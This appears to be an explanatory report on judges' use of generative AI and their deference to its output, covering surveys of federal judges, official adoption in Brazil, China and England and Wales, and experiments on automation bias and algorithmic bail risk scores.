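# Generative AI in Judicial Decision-Making: Judges' Deference to AI Output and the Legitimacy of Rulings

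## How judges use generative AI, and the terms needed to discuss it

Generative AI is software that produces new text in response to a request. The products that concern courts are mostly large language models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and legal research tools that run on such models. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, judges in several countries have begun to use these products to find cases, summarise evidence and draft text. So have their law clerks, the lawyers who research and write for a judge. The judge who signs an order is responsible for all of it, even if a clerk or an AI product wrote the first draft. This raises the questions of how much weight judges give to AI output and whether the resulting rulings deserve acceptance and receive it.

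### One motion, from filing to appeal

In a US federal trial court, one side can file a motion for summary judgment, arguing that the judge should decide the case without a trial because the evidence leaves no real dispute about any fact that matters. The motion comes with a brief, which sets out the legal argument, and exhibits such as contracts, emails and transcripts of sworn interviews. The other side files an opposition, and the first side replies.

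A case file can contain AI-generated text before anyone in the judge's chambers opens it. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reproduces comments from federal judges about self-represented litigants who use AI to generate long, sophisticated-looking and often frivolous filings. Lawyers also use AI to generate filings, and one judge, whose caseload has ranged from 3,500 to 5,500 cases at a time, doubted that chambers would notice an invented case in a lawyer's brief unless opposing counsel pointed it out.

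A clerk then researches the law. On Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American research platforms, the clerk can type a question in ordinary language and receive a written answer with links to cases. Several judges in the survey described this as a starting point for an unfamiliar subject, to be followed by conventional research.

The clerk also has to master the record, meaning the evidence and filings in the case, which can run to thousands of pages. Judge Scott Schlegel of a Louisiana appeals court told the ABA Journal that he uses AI to search records and summarise testimony, and that it saves time because the results cite directly to the record. Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge in California, uses it to create timelines and summarise transcripts. Mistakes in a summary can be hard to catch because people use it to avoid reading the original. One judge in the survey had heard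 from a colleague whose AI summary of a transcript included a witness who never testified. AI may also produce the transcript itself. The Law Gazette reports that the courts service in England and Wales is to test how accurately its own AI tool records Crown Court proceedings.

Before a hearing, Goddard sometimes gives the parties' briefs to an AI tool and asks it what questions a judge should ask the parties. She says that some of the suggestions are "junk", but that weighing them helps her think.

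The clerk usually writes the draft order next. AI might supply the standard paragraph on when summary judgment is proper, polish the prose, or produce the whole first version. A draft written after the judge has settled on an outcome mainly supplies wording, but one written earlier proposes a conclusion with reasons, and the judge's own thinking starts from there.

The judge reviews the draft against the briefs and the record, as closely as time allows, and may not know that AI contributed to it. AI can also help with this review. Goddard and her clerks use it to look for invented cases before an order goes out. Once the judge signs, the court enters the order on the docket, the public register of the case. The order then binds the parties, and other lawyers can find and cite it. This is why Schlegel worries about judicial error. He says a lawyer's mistake may bring a sanction, but "when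 judges do it, it becomes the law". Federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey have already had to withdraw faulty rulings.

If the judge grants the motion, the losing side can appeal, and the appeals court will consider the question from scratch on the same record, perhaps with AI searches of its own. That safeguard works only if the losing side can afford to appeal and is willing to do so.

### How a language model writes, and why it can be wrong

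A large language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It calculates a probability for every token that could come next, based on the text so far. Software picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Suppose a draft order breaks off at "the motion for summary judgment is". A model might assign 55% to "granted", 40% to "denied" and the remaining 5% to all other tokens. If a clerk has pasted the briefs into the request, their contents change those percentages, so the output depends partly on the case.

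The probabilities come from training. Developers run the model over enormous quantities of text and adjust its internal numbers whenever its predictions miss. They then train it further, on examples and ratings of good answers, so that it answers a question instead of merely continuing it. Because the software normally picks tokens with some randomness, the same request can produce different answers on different days. Ferrari, Narang and Chien (2025), in *JudgeGPT*, regard this as a particular difficulty for courts, which owe litigants consistency. (Their article compares the courts of Brazil, China and the United States; it shares its title with an AI assistant for judges in Pakistan but does not study it.)

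In the basic procedure, the model does not look anything up. Legal citations follow a rigid pattern of party names, volume, reporter, page and year, so a model trained on many of them can produce a correctly formatted citation to a case that no court decided. This is called a hallucination, which means output that states something false or non-existent as fact. The model produces true and false statements by the same process and in the same confident tone, so readers can't tell them apart by style. A law clerk for one of the judges in the American survey finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question. Of the 11 cases the tool cited, 10 did not exist.

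Retrieval-augmented generation is the usual remedy, and it is the design behind many legal research products. It adds a search before the writing:

1. The provider divides a document collection, such as a database of court decisions, into passages and indexes them, often by turning each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. When a user asks a question, the system converts the question in the same way and finds the passages that lie closest to it.
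3. The system places those passages in front of the language model together with the question.
4. The model writes an answer from them, with links to the sources.

This makes wholly invented cases much less likely and gives the reader something to check, but other errors remain. The search may miss the controlling decision or return one that a higher court has since overruled. It may pick out a passage from a dissent, or one in which a court was only describing a party's argument. A language model still writes the answer by predicting tokens, so it can misstate a holding (the point of law that a case actually decided) or cite a real case for a proposition it does not support. Jaitley and colleagues likewise distinguish fake cases, which access to a case database helps prevent, from errors such as a wrong summary of a holding, which are harder to eliminate. These remaining errors also take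 a busy judge longer to catch, because a search is enough to expose a non-existent case, while someone has to read a real case to discover that it says something else.

### Deference and legitimacy

Deference means giving an automated output weight in a decision, whether or not the output merits it. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output when other available information shows it is wrong, or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a judge defers sensibly by relying on an AI tool's list of leading cases after reading several of them and finding them apt. But a judge may well be showing automation bias if they sign an AI-generated draft that misquotes a precedent when the losing party's brief quotes it correctly.

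People use the word "legitimacy" to mean different things. *Legitimacy and the Constitution* (2005), by the constitutional scholar Richard Fallon, separates sociological legitimacy from legal and moral legitimacy. Sociological legitimacy is the extent to which people regard a court or its decision as rightful and worth obeying, for reasons other than fear of punishment. Researchers can study it with surveys and experiments. Legal and moral legitimacy, often grouped together as normative legitimacy, concern whether the court or decision deserves that acceptance, which polls cannot settle. A court can have sociological legitimacy without normative legitimacy, or the reverse. For example, the public might lose confidence in a judge who uses AI carefully and discloses it, but keep trusting one who signs AI-generated text without reading it and tells no one.

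A further distinction within sociological legitimacy, between specific and diffuse support, comes from the political scientist David Easton's *A Systems Analysis of Political Life* (1965). Specific support is satisfaction with what an institution has just done. Diffuse support is a more lasting attachment to the institution that leads people to put up with decisions they dislike. James Gibson, Gregory Caldeira and Lester Spence applied the idea to courts in *Measuring Attitudes toward the United States Supreme Court* (2003). They measured diffuse support by asking people about proposals such as doing away with the Court if it made many unpopular decisions, instead of asking whether they liked its recent rulings. So when someone reads about a single AI-assisted ruling and calls it unfair, that is evidence about specific support. Whether many such rulings would weaken diffuse support for the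 courts is a separate question that is harder to test.

### What American judges report

Until recently, estimates of how often judges use generative AI were largely guesswork. Judge Samuel Thumma of Arizona, who speaks about AI at judicial conferences, asks his audiences who has knowingly used an AI tool and estimates that about half say they have. Jaitley and colleagues conducted a more systematic survey. From a list of 1,738 active federal judges, they drew a random sample of 502, in proportion to four types of judge, and emailed them a short questionnaire in December 2025. They received 112 replies, a response rate of 22.3%.

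Of those 112 judges, about 62% had used at least one of twelve named AI tools in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. The most widely used were Westlaw's AI research features, which 38.4% had used at least rarely, compared with 28.6% for ChatGPT. The most common tasks were legal research (30.0%) and document review (15.5%). Very few judges reported using AI to draft case documents or to help decide cases. Only 1.8% (two judges) used it to draft documents filed in cases, another 1.8% said they used it to "make decisions", and 4.5% used it to inform decisions.

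The answers are not entirely consistent. When asked about tasks, 51% said they did not use AI in their work at all, but only 38.4% had answered "never" for every tool. Fifteen judges account for the gap, and three of them had reported weekly use. The researchers suggest oversight or very occasional use as explanations. They also chose not to define AI, so some judges may not think of a feature inside Westlaw as AI.

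Judges reported somewhat higher AI use among the people who work for them, with 39.8% saying that others in chambers used AI for legal research. This figure may be too low, since judges can report only the use they know about, and a few respondents said they did not know.

Chambers' policies on AI vary widely. A third of the judges permit their staff to use it (25.9%) or permit and encourage it (7.4%). Another 17.6% discourage it without a formal ban, 20.4% formally prohibit it, and 24.1% have no official policy. These categories overlap in practice. One judge who encourages AI use forbids using it to generate the content of orders or opinions, while another who formally prohibits it lets clerks use Westlaw's AI for research. On training, 45.5% said that their court administration had offered none, and 15.7% were unsure.

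| Type of judge | Replies (response rate) | Weekly or daily use | Never used a listed tool | Permit AI in chambers | Formally prohibit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy | 31 (33.7%) | 32.2% | 35.5% | 30.0% | 6.7% |
| Magistrate | 32 (18.1%) | 21.9% | 37.5% | 40.0% | 26.7% |
| District | 43 (23.6%) | 13.9% | 46.5% | 33.4% | 26.2% |

The table leaves out appeals judges, of whom only six replied. The other groups are also small, with margins of error of roughly 14 to 17 percentage points, so the differences between them are suggestive at most.

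For the whole sample, Jaitley and colleagues give a margin of about nine points either way on an answer near 50%. Daniel Linna, who co-led the study, told Northwestern Engineering, for *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools*, that a random sample provides "a good foundation for extrapolating" to all federal judges. That is fair as far as the selection goes, and random sampling is a real improvement on an informal poll. But the margin of error covers only the chance involved in selecting judges, not any bias from the 390 who were sent the questionnaire and did not reply. The share of sampled judges who had ever used an AI tool would be about 14% if none of those 390 had used one, and about 91% if all of them had. Neither extreme is believable, but the range shows how much the estimate depends on assuming that the judges who did not reply resemble those who did. Judges interested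 in AI may have been more likely to reply, or judges who use it may have preferred not to say so, and the researchers acknowledge both possibilities. The safest reading is that some use was already common among the judges who replied, but routine use was not. The figures are also a year old and do not cover state judges, who make up most of the American bench.

*Judicial use of generative AI*, from the National Center for State Courts (NCSC), a non-profit organisation that supports American courts, describes 13 one-hour interviews with state and federal judges in ten states, held in October and November 2025. The judges served on courts ranging from trial courts to courts of last resort. The project chose judges who were early adopters, so the fact that all of them used generative AI doesn't show how common such use is among judges. They said the main benefit was saving time, especially on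 repetitive or low-risk work, and some used AI to make drafts more readable or to summarise rulings for the public. They worried about hallucinations, confidentiality, public perception and the loss of skills among young lawyers.

They also agreed unanimously that judges must remain "the deciders". That principle establishes who announces the outcome, but not how far an AI summary or draft has already pushed the judge towards one, and people do not always recognise what has influenced their thinking. The NCSC carried out the project in a consortium with the Thomson Reuters Institute, whose parent company sells Westlaw and the AI assistant CoCounsel.

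### Official adoption in Brazil, China, and England and Wales

American federal judges have mostly found their own way to these tools. Elsewhere, courts and governments have built them or ordered them.

Brazil has gone furthest in building generative AI for its own courts. Ferrari and colleagues report that the country had about 83.8 million active proceedings in 2023 and that each judge must close an average of more than 2,000 cases a year. Many judges began by using ChatGPT or Claude on personal subscriptions. The courts then developed their own systems. ASSIS, at the Rio de Janeiro state court, drafts decisions from the case file and existing case law. Logos, at the Superior Court of Justice, helps to prepare draft rulings, and ChatJT serves the labour courts. MARIA, at the Supreme Court, drafts summaries and headnotes that the justices can edit. A national resolution, issued in March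 2025 with a 120-day transition period, requires human review before AI text enters a decision and forbids judges to ask generative AI what the outcome should be. Isabela Ferrari, a Brazilian federal judge, helped to draft that resolution, so her account is well informed but not independent.

China's leadership has pushed courts to adopt AI, and one stated aim is to make judgments more uniform. From 2015, the courts introduced systems that find comparable past cases, suggest outcomes and draft judgments. In November 2024 the Supreme People's Court unveiled FaXin, a national language model with a database of 320 million legal documents and related entries. According to Ferrari and colleagues, the system alerts a supervisor when a judge's decision departs from its recommendation, and the record is used in the judge's performance review. If it works that way in practice, Chinese judges have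 a career reason to defer to it, as well as any psychological one. However, their account of China relies on public documents and secondary literature, and they note that it is unclear how many decisions AI assists. Studies of an older system in Shanghai found that it was used mainly in simple, high-volume cases.

England and Wales are at an earlier stage. On 9 June 2026 the government announced AI legal assistants for the Crown Court, which tries serious criminal cases and had a backlog of 80,200 cases at the end of 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *Lammy announces AI legal assistants for Crown Courts at London Tech Week*. According to the government's press release, *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims*, the assistants will help "legal professionals and staff" with research and case analysis after testing in controlled settings, and a separate tool will help judges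 identify cases ready for trial and group similar hearings. Some coverage nevertheless presented the assistants as tools for judges, and New Law Journal's *Artificial intelligence roll-out to tackle Crown Court delays* (2026) included judges among the users of a technology "yet to be developed". The legal scholar Oisin Suttle argued in Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"* that the line between support and decision can blur, because a model that analyses a case shapes what the human decides, particularly when that human is short of time.

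The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, of 9 October 2026, commits it to AI that will "support but not replace judicial decision-making". Pilots so far have covered summaries, transcription, chronologies and document analysis (Rose, *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*, 2026). Judges may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the UK and have web access switched off. A steering group under the lead judge for AI will assess each new product or use before it can go ahead (Scottish Legal News, *England*, 2026).

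## Why people follow automated advice, and how to measure it

Court policies that let AI support judges but not replace them assume that people notice when its output is wrong and then disregard it. Psychologists have tested that assumption since the 1990s, at first with pilots, later with doctors, and now with users of language models. Few of their experiments involve judges, so the results suggest what might go wrong when judges use AI but don't establish how often it does.

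### Following bad advice and missing what is absent

Researchers divide automation bias into errors of commission (following bad advice) and errors of omission (missing what the system did not flag). A judge who relies on an AI research memo that leaves out the controlling decision makes an error of omission.

Omissions are harder to catch. In *From Process to Evidence*, a study of New York's court rules on AI, Williams (2026) points out that a reader can check a quotation against its source but can't tell from the text that a case is missing. The reader can find the omission only by redoing the research that the tool was meant to save. Williams mentions a New York judge who considered omissions a major problem with AI-generated filings because the filings ignored controlling decisions of the state's appeals courts. A rule that tells judges to review AI output therefore works much better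 against errors of commission than against omissions.

### Why people defer

People come to trust a system that has been right before. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Because every participant saw the ten correct suggestions first, the experiment cannot show how much of the drop in accuracy came from the trust they built.

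Deferring also saves effort. In a 2010 review, summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey explained automation bias as a matter of attention, with people skipping independent checks, especially when they have a lot of other work. People also defer more when an output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education. A judge with thousands of cases and long records faces both conditions.

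Responsibility can become unclear when several people and a machine contribute to a decision. A clerk may assume that the research platform has checked the citations, while the judge assumes that the clerk has. Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a registration page for a trial with doctors, lists this "diffusion of responsibility" as a possible cause of automation bias, though the trial did not isolate it. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found less automation bias among people they held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. A judge's signature creates this kind of accountability if someone is likely to discover the mistake.

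Anchoring can affect even people who have no reason to trust the source. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1974) found that a number from a wheel of fortune shifted people's estimates of the percentage of United Nations members that are African countries. An AI draft or recommended sentence is a far more plausible starting point than a number from a wheel, and it often arrives before the judge has formed a view.

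Finally, language models write well, and it seems likely that polished prose increases deference, although *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that none of the studies it identified had tested this directly. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. Their written judgments at first looked legally valid even to the expert jury, but every model scored zero for its use of legal provisions. A model's stated confidence is also a poor guide to its accuracy. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested three AI products on 60 problems in Indian contract law. Meta AI made high-confidence errors on 31.7% of them, with an average stated confidence of 9.1 out of 10, while ChatGPT made them on 6.7%.

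### Rejecting good advice, and choosing what fits

People can also trust a system too little. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts, some of them wrong, were less willing to rely on it afterwards, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. A judge who finds one invented case in a research tool's output might likewise stop using the tool, even if it is still better than the alternative.

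Others take the advice that suits them. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Green and Chen in which people assessed defendants with the help of an algorithm. Participants were more likely to follow the algorithm when it predicted a high risk for a black defendant or a low risk for a white one. This deference is particularly hard to detect because people can cite the algorithm as an independent reason for a conclusion they already favoured.

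### Measuring reliance

When advice is either right or wrong, and a person either follows or rejects it, there are four possible outcomes:

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate self-reliance |

Williams reduces these to two rates: how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. A study needs to measure both, because someone who accepts all output scores perfectly on the first and zero on the second.

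For numerical judgments, researchers use the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final judgment − initial judgment) / (advice − initial judgment)

Suppose a judge first thinks 24 months is the right sentence, sees an AI recommendation of 36 months and settles on 33. The judge moved 9 of the 12 months towards the recommendation, so the weight of advice is 9/12, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means the judge ignored the advice, and 1 means the judge adopted it completely. The formula does not work when the advice matches the initial view, because the denominator is zero. It also does not show whether the move was wise, since the judge should have moved further if 36 months was the right sentence.

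The formula also requires an initial view, which many studies lack. They instead report how often people agree with a system, which can be misleading. Suppose judges agree with an AI tool on 90 motions out of 100. The tool has barely changed the overall pattern if judges without it would have reached the same result in 88 of them, but has changed it a great deal if they would have done so in only 60. Agudo and colleagues cite a real example from Catalonia, where officials depart only 3.2% of the time from RisCanvi, a system that estimates prisoners' risk of reoffending. That may be extreme deference, but we cannot tell from the figure alone what the officials would have decided without the system.

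Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) argue in *Man and Machine* that measuring the effect of advice in courts likewise requires comparing decisions made with and without it. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial of a medical chatbot, made that comparison in real consultations. A classifier did little better than chance at distinguishing the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. This is evidence against wholesale copying, although the test could have missed subtler influence.

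Another option is to record people's views before and after the advice and count the changes. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists made 560 assessments with AI support, judging whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%. They switched to the AI's side of that line 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and replacing a correct judgment with a wrong one in 38. The study divides the 38 by all 560 assessments and reports an automation bias rate of about 7%, but those 38 cases make up 57% of the switches.

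### Judging before or after seeing the AI's answer

Agudo and colleagues tested whether it helps people to form their own view before seeing the AI's. Their first experiment had 150 participants from Spain, nearly all without a background in justice. Each participant read about three criminal cases. Each case had seven witness statements, which either all pointed to guilt or all pointed to innocence. A fictitious AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

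The 76 participants in the AI-first group saw the system's rating, confirmed or modified it, and then gave their own judgment with the rating no longer on screen. The 74 in the judgment-first group gave their own judgment before seeing the rating, which they could then confirm or modify. Both groups judged the probability of guilt to be high, medium or low.

The second experiment had 260 Spanish-speaking participants from several countries, 132 of them in the AI-first group. It used nine cases with clearer evidence, and the AI was wrong in three. Participants now gave their own judgments of the probability of guilt on a scale from 0 (low) to 100 (high).

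| Result | Judgment first | AI first |
|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1** | | |
| Own judgment correct, AI wrong | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Own judgment correct in both cases where AI was right | 35.1% | 63.2% |
| Correct after confirming or modifying wrong AI rating | 43.2% | 34.2% |
| **Experiment 2** | | |
| Mean guilt rating, innocent defendant, AI wrong | 18.1 | 28.2 |
| Mean guilt rating, guilty defendant, AI wrong | 79.8 | 70.8 |
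| Mean guilt rating, innocent defendant, AI right | 18.9 | 16.9 |
| Mean guilt rating, guilty defendant, AI right | 77.8 | 81.3 |
| Correct in all three cases after confirming or modifying wrong AI rating | 31.3% | 29.5% |

("Innocent" and "guilty" here mean what the witness statements indicated.)

Seeing a wrong rating first made people's own judgments less accurate in both experiments. Seeing a correct one first improved accuracy in the first experiment, but the differences in the second were not statistically significant.

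But the advantage of judging first did not last. In the first experiment, 66.2% of the group that judged first got the third case right on their own, but only 43.2% were right after they saw the AI's rating and confirmed or modified it. By then they were not significantly more accurate than the AI-first group, and the second experiment had the same result.

Few participants adopted the wrong rating. In the first experiment, 25 of the 150 did so, 58 gave the correct answer, and the other 67 chose "medium", which neither the AI nor the witnesses supported. The AI did not persuade those 67 people, but it seems to have made them doubt evidence that pointed clearly one way. A study that counted only agreement with the AI would have recorded them as resisting it.

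Agudo and colleagues suggest that a person should decide first, the AI should then offer a second opinion, and another person should examine any disagreement. An appeals panel comes close to this arrangement, but a trial judge working with one clerk does not.

*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tested the same question with AI-generated text and got a more encouraging result. Yan divided 240 trainee teachers in China equally into judgment-first, AI-first and no-AI groups. They read 12 classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. The two AI groups received recommendations that Yan had drafted with GPT-4 and revised so that half were misleading.

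When the recommendation was misleading, 53.5% of final answers in the judgment-first group were correct, compared with 37.3% in the AI-first group. The AI-first group reproduced the misleading plan and reason in full 46.8% of the time, compared with 25.8% for the judgment-first group. With good recommendations, the two groups did about equally well (65.2% and 66.2%). The AI-first group also did worse with misleading advice than the group that had no AI, which is evidence that its members deferred to the AI and didn't just agree with it. The judgment-first group did not differ significantly from the group that had no AI.

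It isn't clear why judging first protected the final decision in Yan's experiment but not in Agudo's. One possible explanation is that Yan's participants had to commit to a reason as well as an answer, which gave them something to compare with the AI's reasoning. If so, a judge might benefit more from writing down a provisional outcome and the main ground for it than from just having an outcome in mind.

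Forming a judgment before seeing the advice may also make the advice less useful. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research on diagnostic software in which suggestions helped doctors who had not yet formed a hypothesis but made little difference to those who had.

### How far people follow language models

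In three experiments from 2026, Shaw and Nave gave people puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the correct answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others. In the first experiment, with 359 participants, those who consulted the chatbot followed it 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% when it was wrong.

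The second figure measures agreement, which overstates the chatbot's influence: many people give the tempting answer without any help, so some of those who "followed" the chatbot would have made the same mistake alone. Comparing accuracy with and without the chatbot is a better measure. People without it solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, including puzzles on which they chose not to consult it. Access to a chatbot that gave wrong answers thus lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points overall. Participants consulted it on only about half of the puzzles it got wrong, so the effect on those who did was probably nearer 27 points.

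Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, although about half of its answers were wrong. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), an article on using AI to interpret contracts, raises a similar concern that plausible and flattering output might make judges overconfident. It adds that AI may not increase error in a legal system that is already imperfect.

The strongest evidence on professionals comes from medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan each diagnosed six fictitious patients. Half received unaltered advice from ChatGPT, and half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Doctors given the unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given the advice with errors. Doctors could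 choose whether to consult the advice, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

### Whether warnings, explanations and expertise help

The evidence on general warnings is mixed. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested a permanent disclaimer on two tasks. When people answered logic questions from the American law school entrance test, the disclaimer reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. When they estimated quantities from images, it did not improve appropriate reliance. Highlighting uncertain words in the logic answers made people better at rejecting bad advice, but they also tended to reject more good advice.

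Warnings about particular answers look more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors advice from ChatGPT that contained errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each answer, calculated from assessments by three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. A court could do the same by running a draft through several models, but it would get no warning of an error that all of them missed.

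Explanations often make people more willing to follow advice without making them better at judging whether it is right. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) asked 308 people difficult factual questions and showed them answers from a language model. When the model was right, adding an explanation raised participants' accuracy from 67.2% to 78.2%. When it was wrong, an explanation lowered their accuracy from 21.8% to 17.2%. Links to sources, without an explanation, raised accuracy in both cases, to 73.4% when the model was right and 31.8% when it was wrong. But participants opened a link in only about a quarter of the tasks, and some said that just seeing sources made an answer more credible. Links in legal research products may likewise help judges who open them, but also make answers seem more credible to judges who never check the sources.

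The format of an explanation matters too. Spitzer and colleagues had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 cases each. Those who received step-by-step reasoning from GPT-4 were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. When the model's main diagnosis was wrong, they followed it about 30% of the time, compared with 63% to 80% for radiologists who received a ranked list of five diagnoses. The researchers suggest that a list creates an illusion of completeness, which would be a concern for any tool that offers a judge a short list of precedents. But radiologists who received a single diagnosis with little or no explanation followed wrong advice only 25% to 31% of the time, so the comparison is better evidence against lists than for step-by-step reasoning.

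*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research that may reconcile these findings. That research found that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A quotation with a link to the exact paragraph meets that condition, but a fluent account of how 40 cases fit together does not.

Expertise seems to reduce automation bias but not eliminate it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that did not find it involved experts doing familiar work. Many of the others used online workers who had no stake in the task, so some laboratory results probably exaggerate the problem for professionals. Yet even the most experienced radiologists in the mammogram study gave the wrong rating more than half the time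 when the AI was wrong. Judges often turn to AI for help with an unfamiliar subject, so they may have the least expertise when they rely on it most.

Training in AI is different from expertise in the task, and it did not fully protect doctors in the Pakistani trial. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output, yet errors in that output still lowered their scores. The course may have reduced the effect, but the trial had no untrained group to test this.

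### Why people check less as tools improve

In another experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. These participants rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others. People check more when they have more to gain from it, which is a problem as AI tools become more accurate, because checking then finds fewer errors.

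The following illustration uses invented numbers. A self-interested user will check a citation only if:

error rate × cost of an error > cost of checking

Suppose a false citation takes the user 10 hours to fix and checking a citation takes 15 minutes. If 20% of the tool's citations are false, each skipped check loses the user 2 hours on average, so checking saves time. If the tool improves and only 1% are false, each skipped check loses the user 6 minutes on average, which is less than the check would take. The user stops checking once the error rate falls below 2.5%.

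Over 1,000 citations, the better tool can lead to a worse document. The worse tool produces 200 false citations, but the user checks every citation and, if the checks are reliable, removes all 200. The better tool produces only 10, but they all remain in the final text because the user checks none.

This is rational for the user, because checking everything would take 250 hours and avoid only 100 hours of expected trouble. But a false citation in a court order also takes up the time of the parties, the appeals court and any lawyer who later relies on it. If each error took up 40 hours across everyone affected, checking would still be worthwhile at an error rate of 1%.

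Checking is even less worthwhile for omissions. If finding a missing precedent means repeating five hours of research, and missing it would set the user back 10 hours, checking saves time only when the tool misses something in more than half of cases. As Williams shows, New York's court rules and guidance call for error rates for particular legal tasks, but nobody has produced them. A judge therefore has to estimate the rate from experience, and a long run of answers without a visible mistake may mean either that the tool is accurate or that no one has checked.

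## What judges did with algorithmic risk scores

Most field evidence on how sitting judges treat automated advice predates generative AI and comes from risk scores, which estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime. American courts use the scores mainly to help decide whether to release someone before trial and what sentence to impose.

### How a score reaches the judge

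One widely used tool is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which the philanthropic foundation Arnold Ventures paid researchers to develop. The researchers examined past cases to find factors that predicted whether a defendant would miss court or commit a new crime, and gave each factor a weight. The PSA uses nine weighted factors covering a person's age, current charge and criminal history, but not race or gender. It produces a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. Each locality sets its own formula for turning the scores into a recommendation.

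In Dane County, Wisconsin, the judicial officer who runs first hearings, called a commissioner, chose mainly between a signature bond, which lets people go home on a signed promise to return, and cash bail, which requires them to deposit money first. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) describes how the score was used in that decision. Court employees searched criminal records, entered the results in a computer program and printed its output for the prosecutor, the public defender and the commissioner. The commissioner read the printout alongside the charges and a police affidavit, heard from both lawyers and usually mentioned the score when announcing the decision, but was free to ignore the program's recommendation. Each hearing took three to seven minutes.

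Algorithmic risk scores are moderately accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools that found an area under the curve between 0.64 and 0.73. This is the probability that a randomly chosen person who later missed court or reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did neither. A coin toss would achieve 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. A judge therefore has reason to consider a score, but also to depart from it sometimes.

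### The Dane County trial

Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, report early results from what they believe was the first randomised trial of algorithmic risk scores in real judicial decisions. The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The commissioner received a printout of the scores only if the case number was even. The early results cover 1,891 cases from the first 12 months, counting only each person's first case.

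Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used a slightly updated version of the same data to compare decisions with recommendations. Their case counts give these figures:

| | Score withheld (943 cases) | Score shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail, when the tool recommended it | 43.3% | 51.6% |
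| Signature bond, when the tool recommended it | 85.1% | 88.6% |
| Cash bail in all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Commissioners' decisions matched the algorithm's recommendation 70% of the time when they had not seen the score and 75.5% of the time when they had. The difference of 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0) is the evidence of deference, since the rest of the agreement would have occurred anyway. Showing the score eliminated a little under a fifth of the disagreements. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mistakenly report 70% as the rate at which judges who saw the score followed it.

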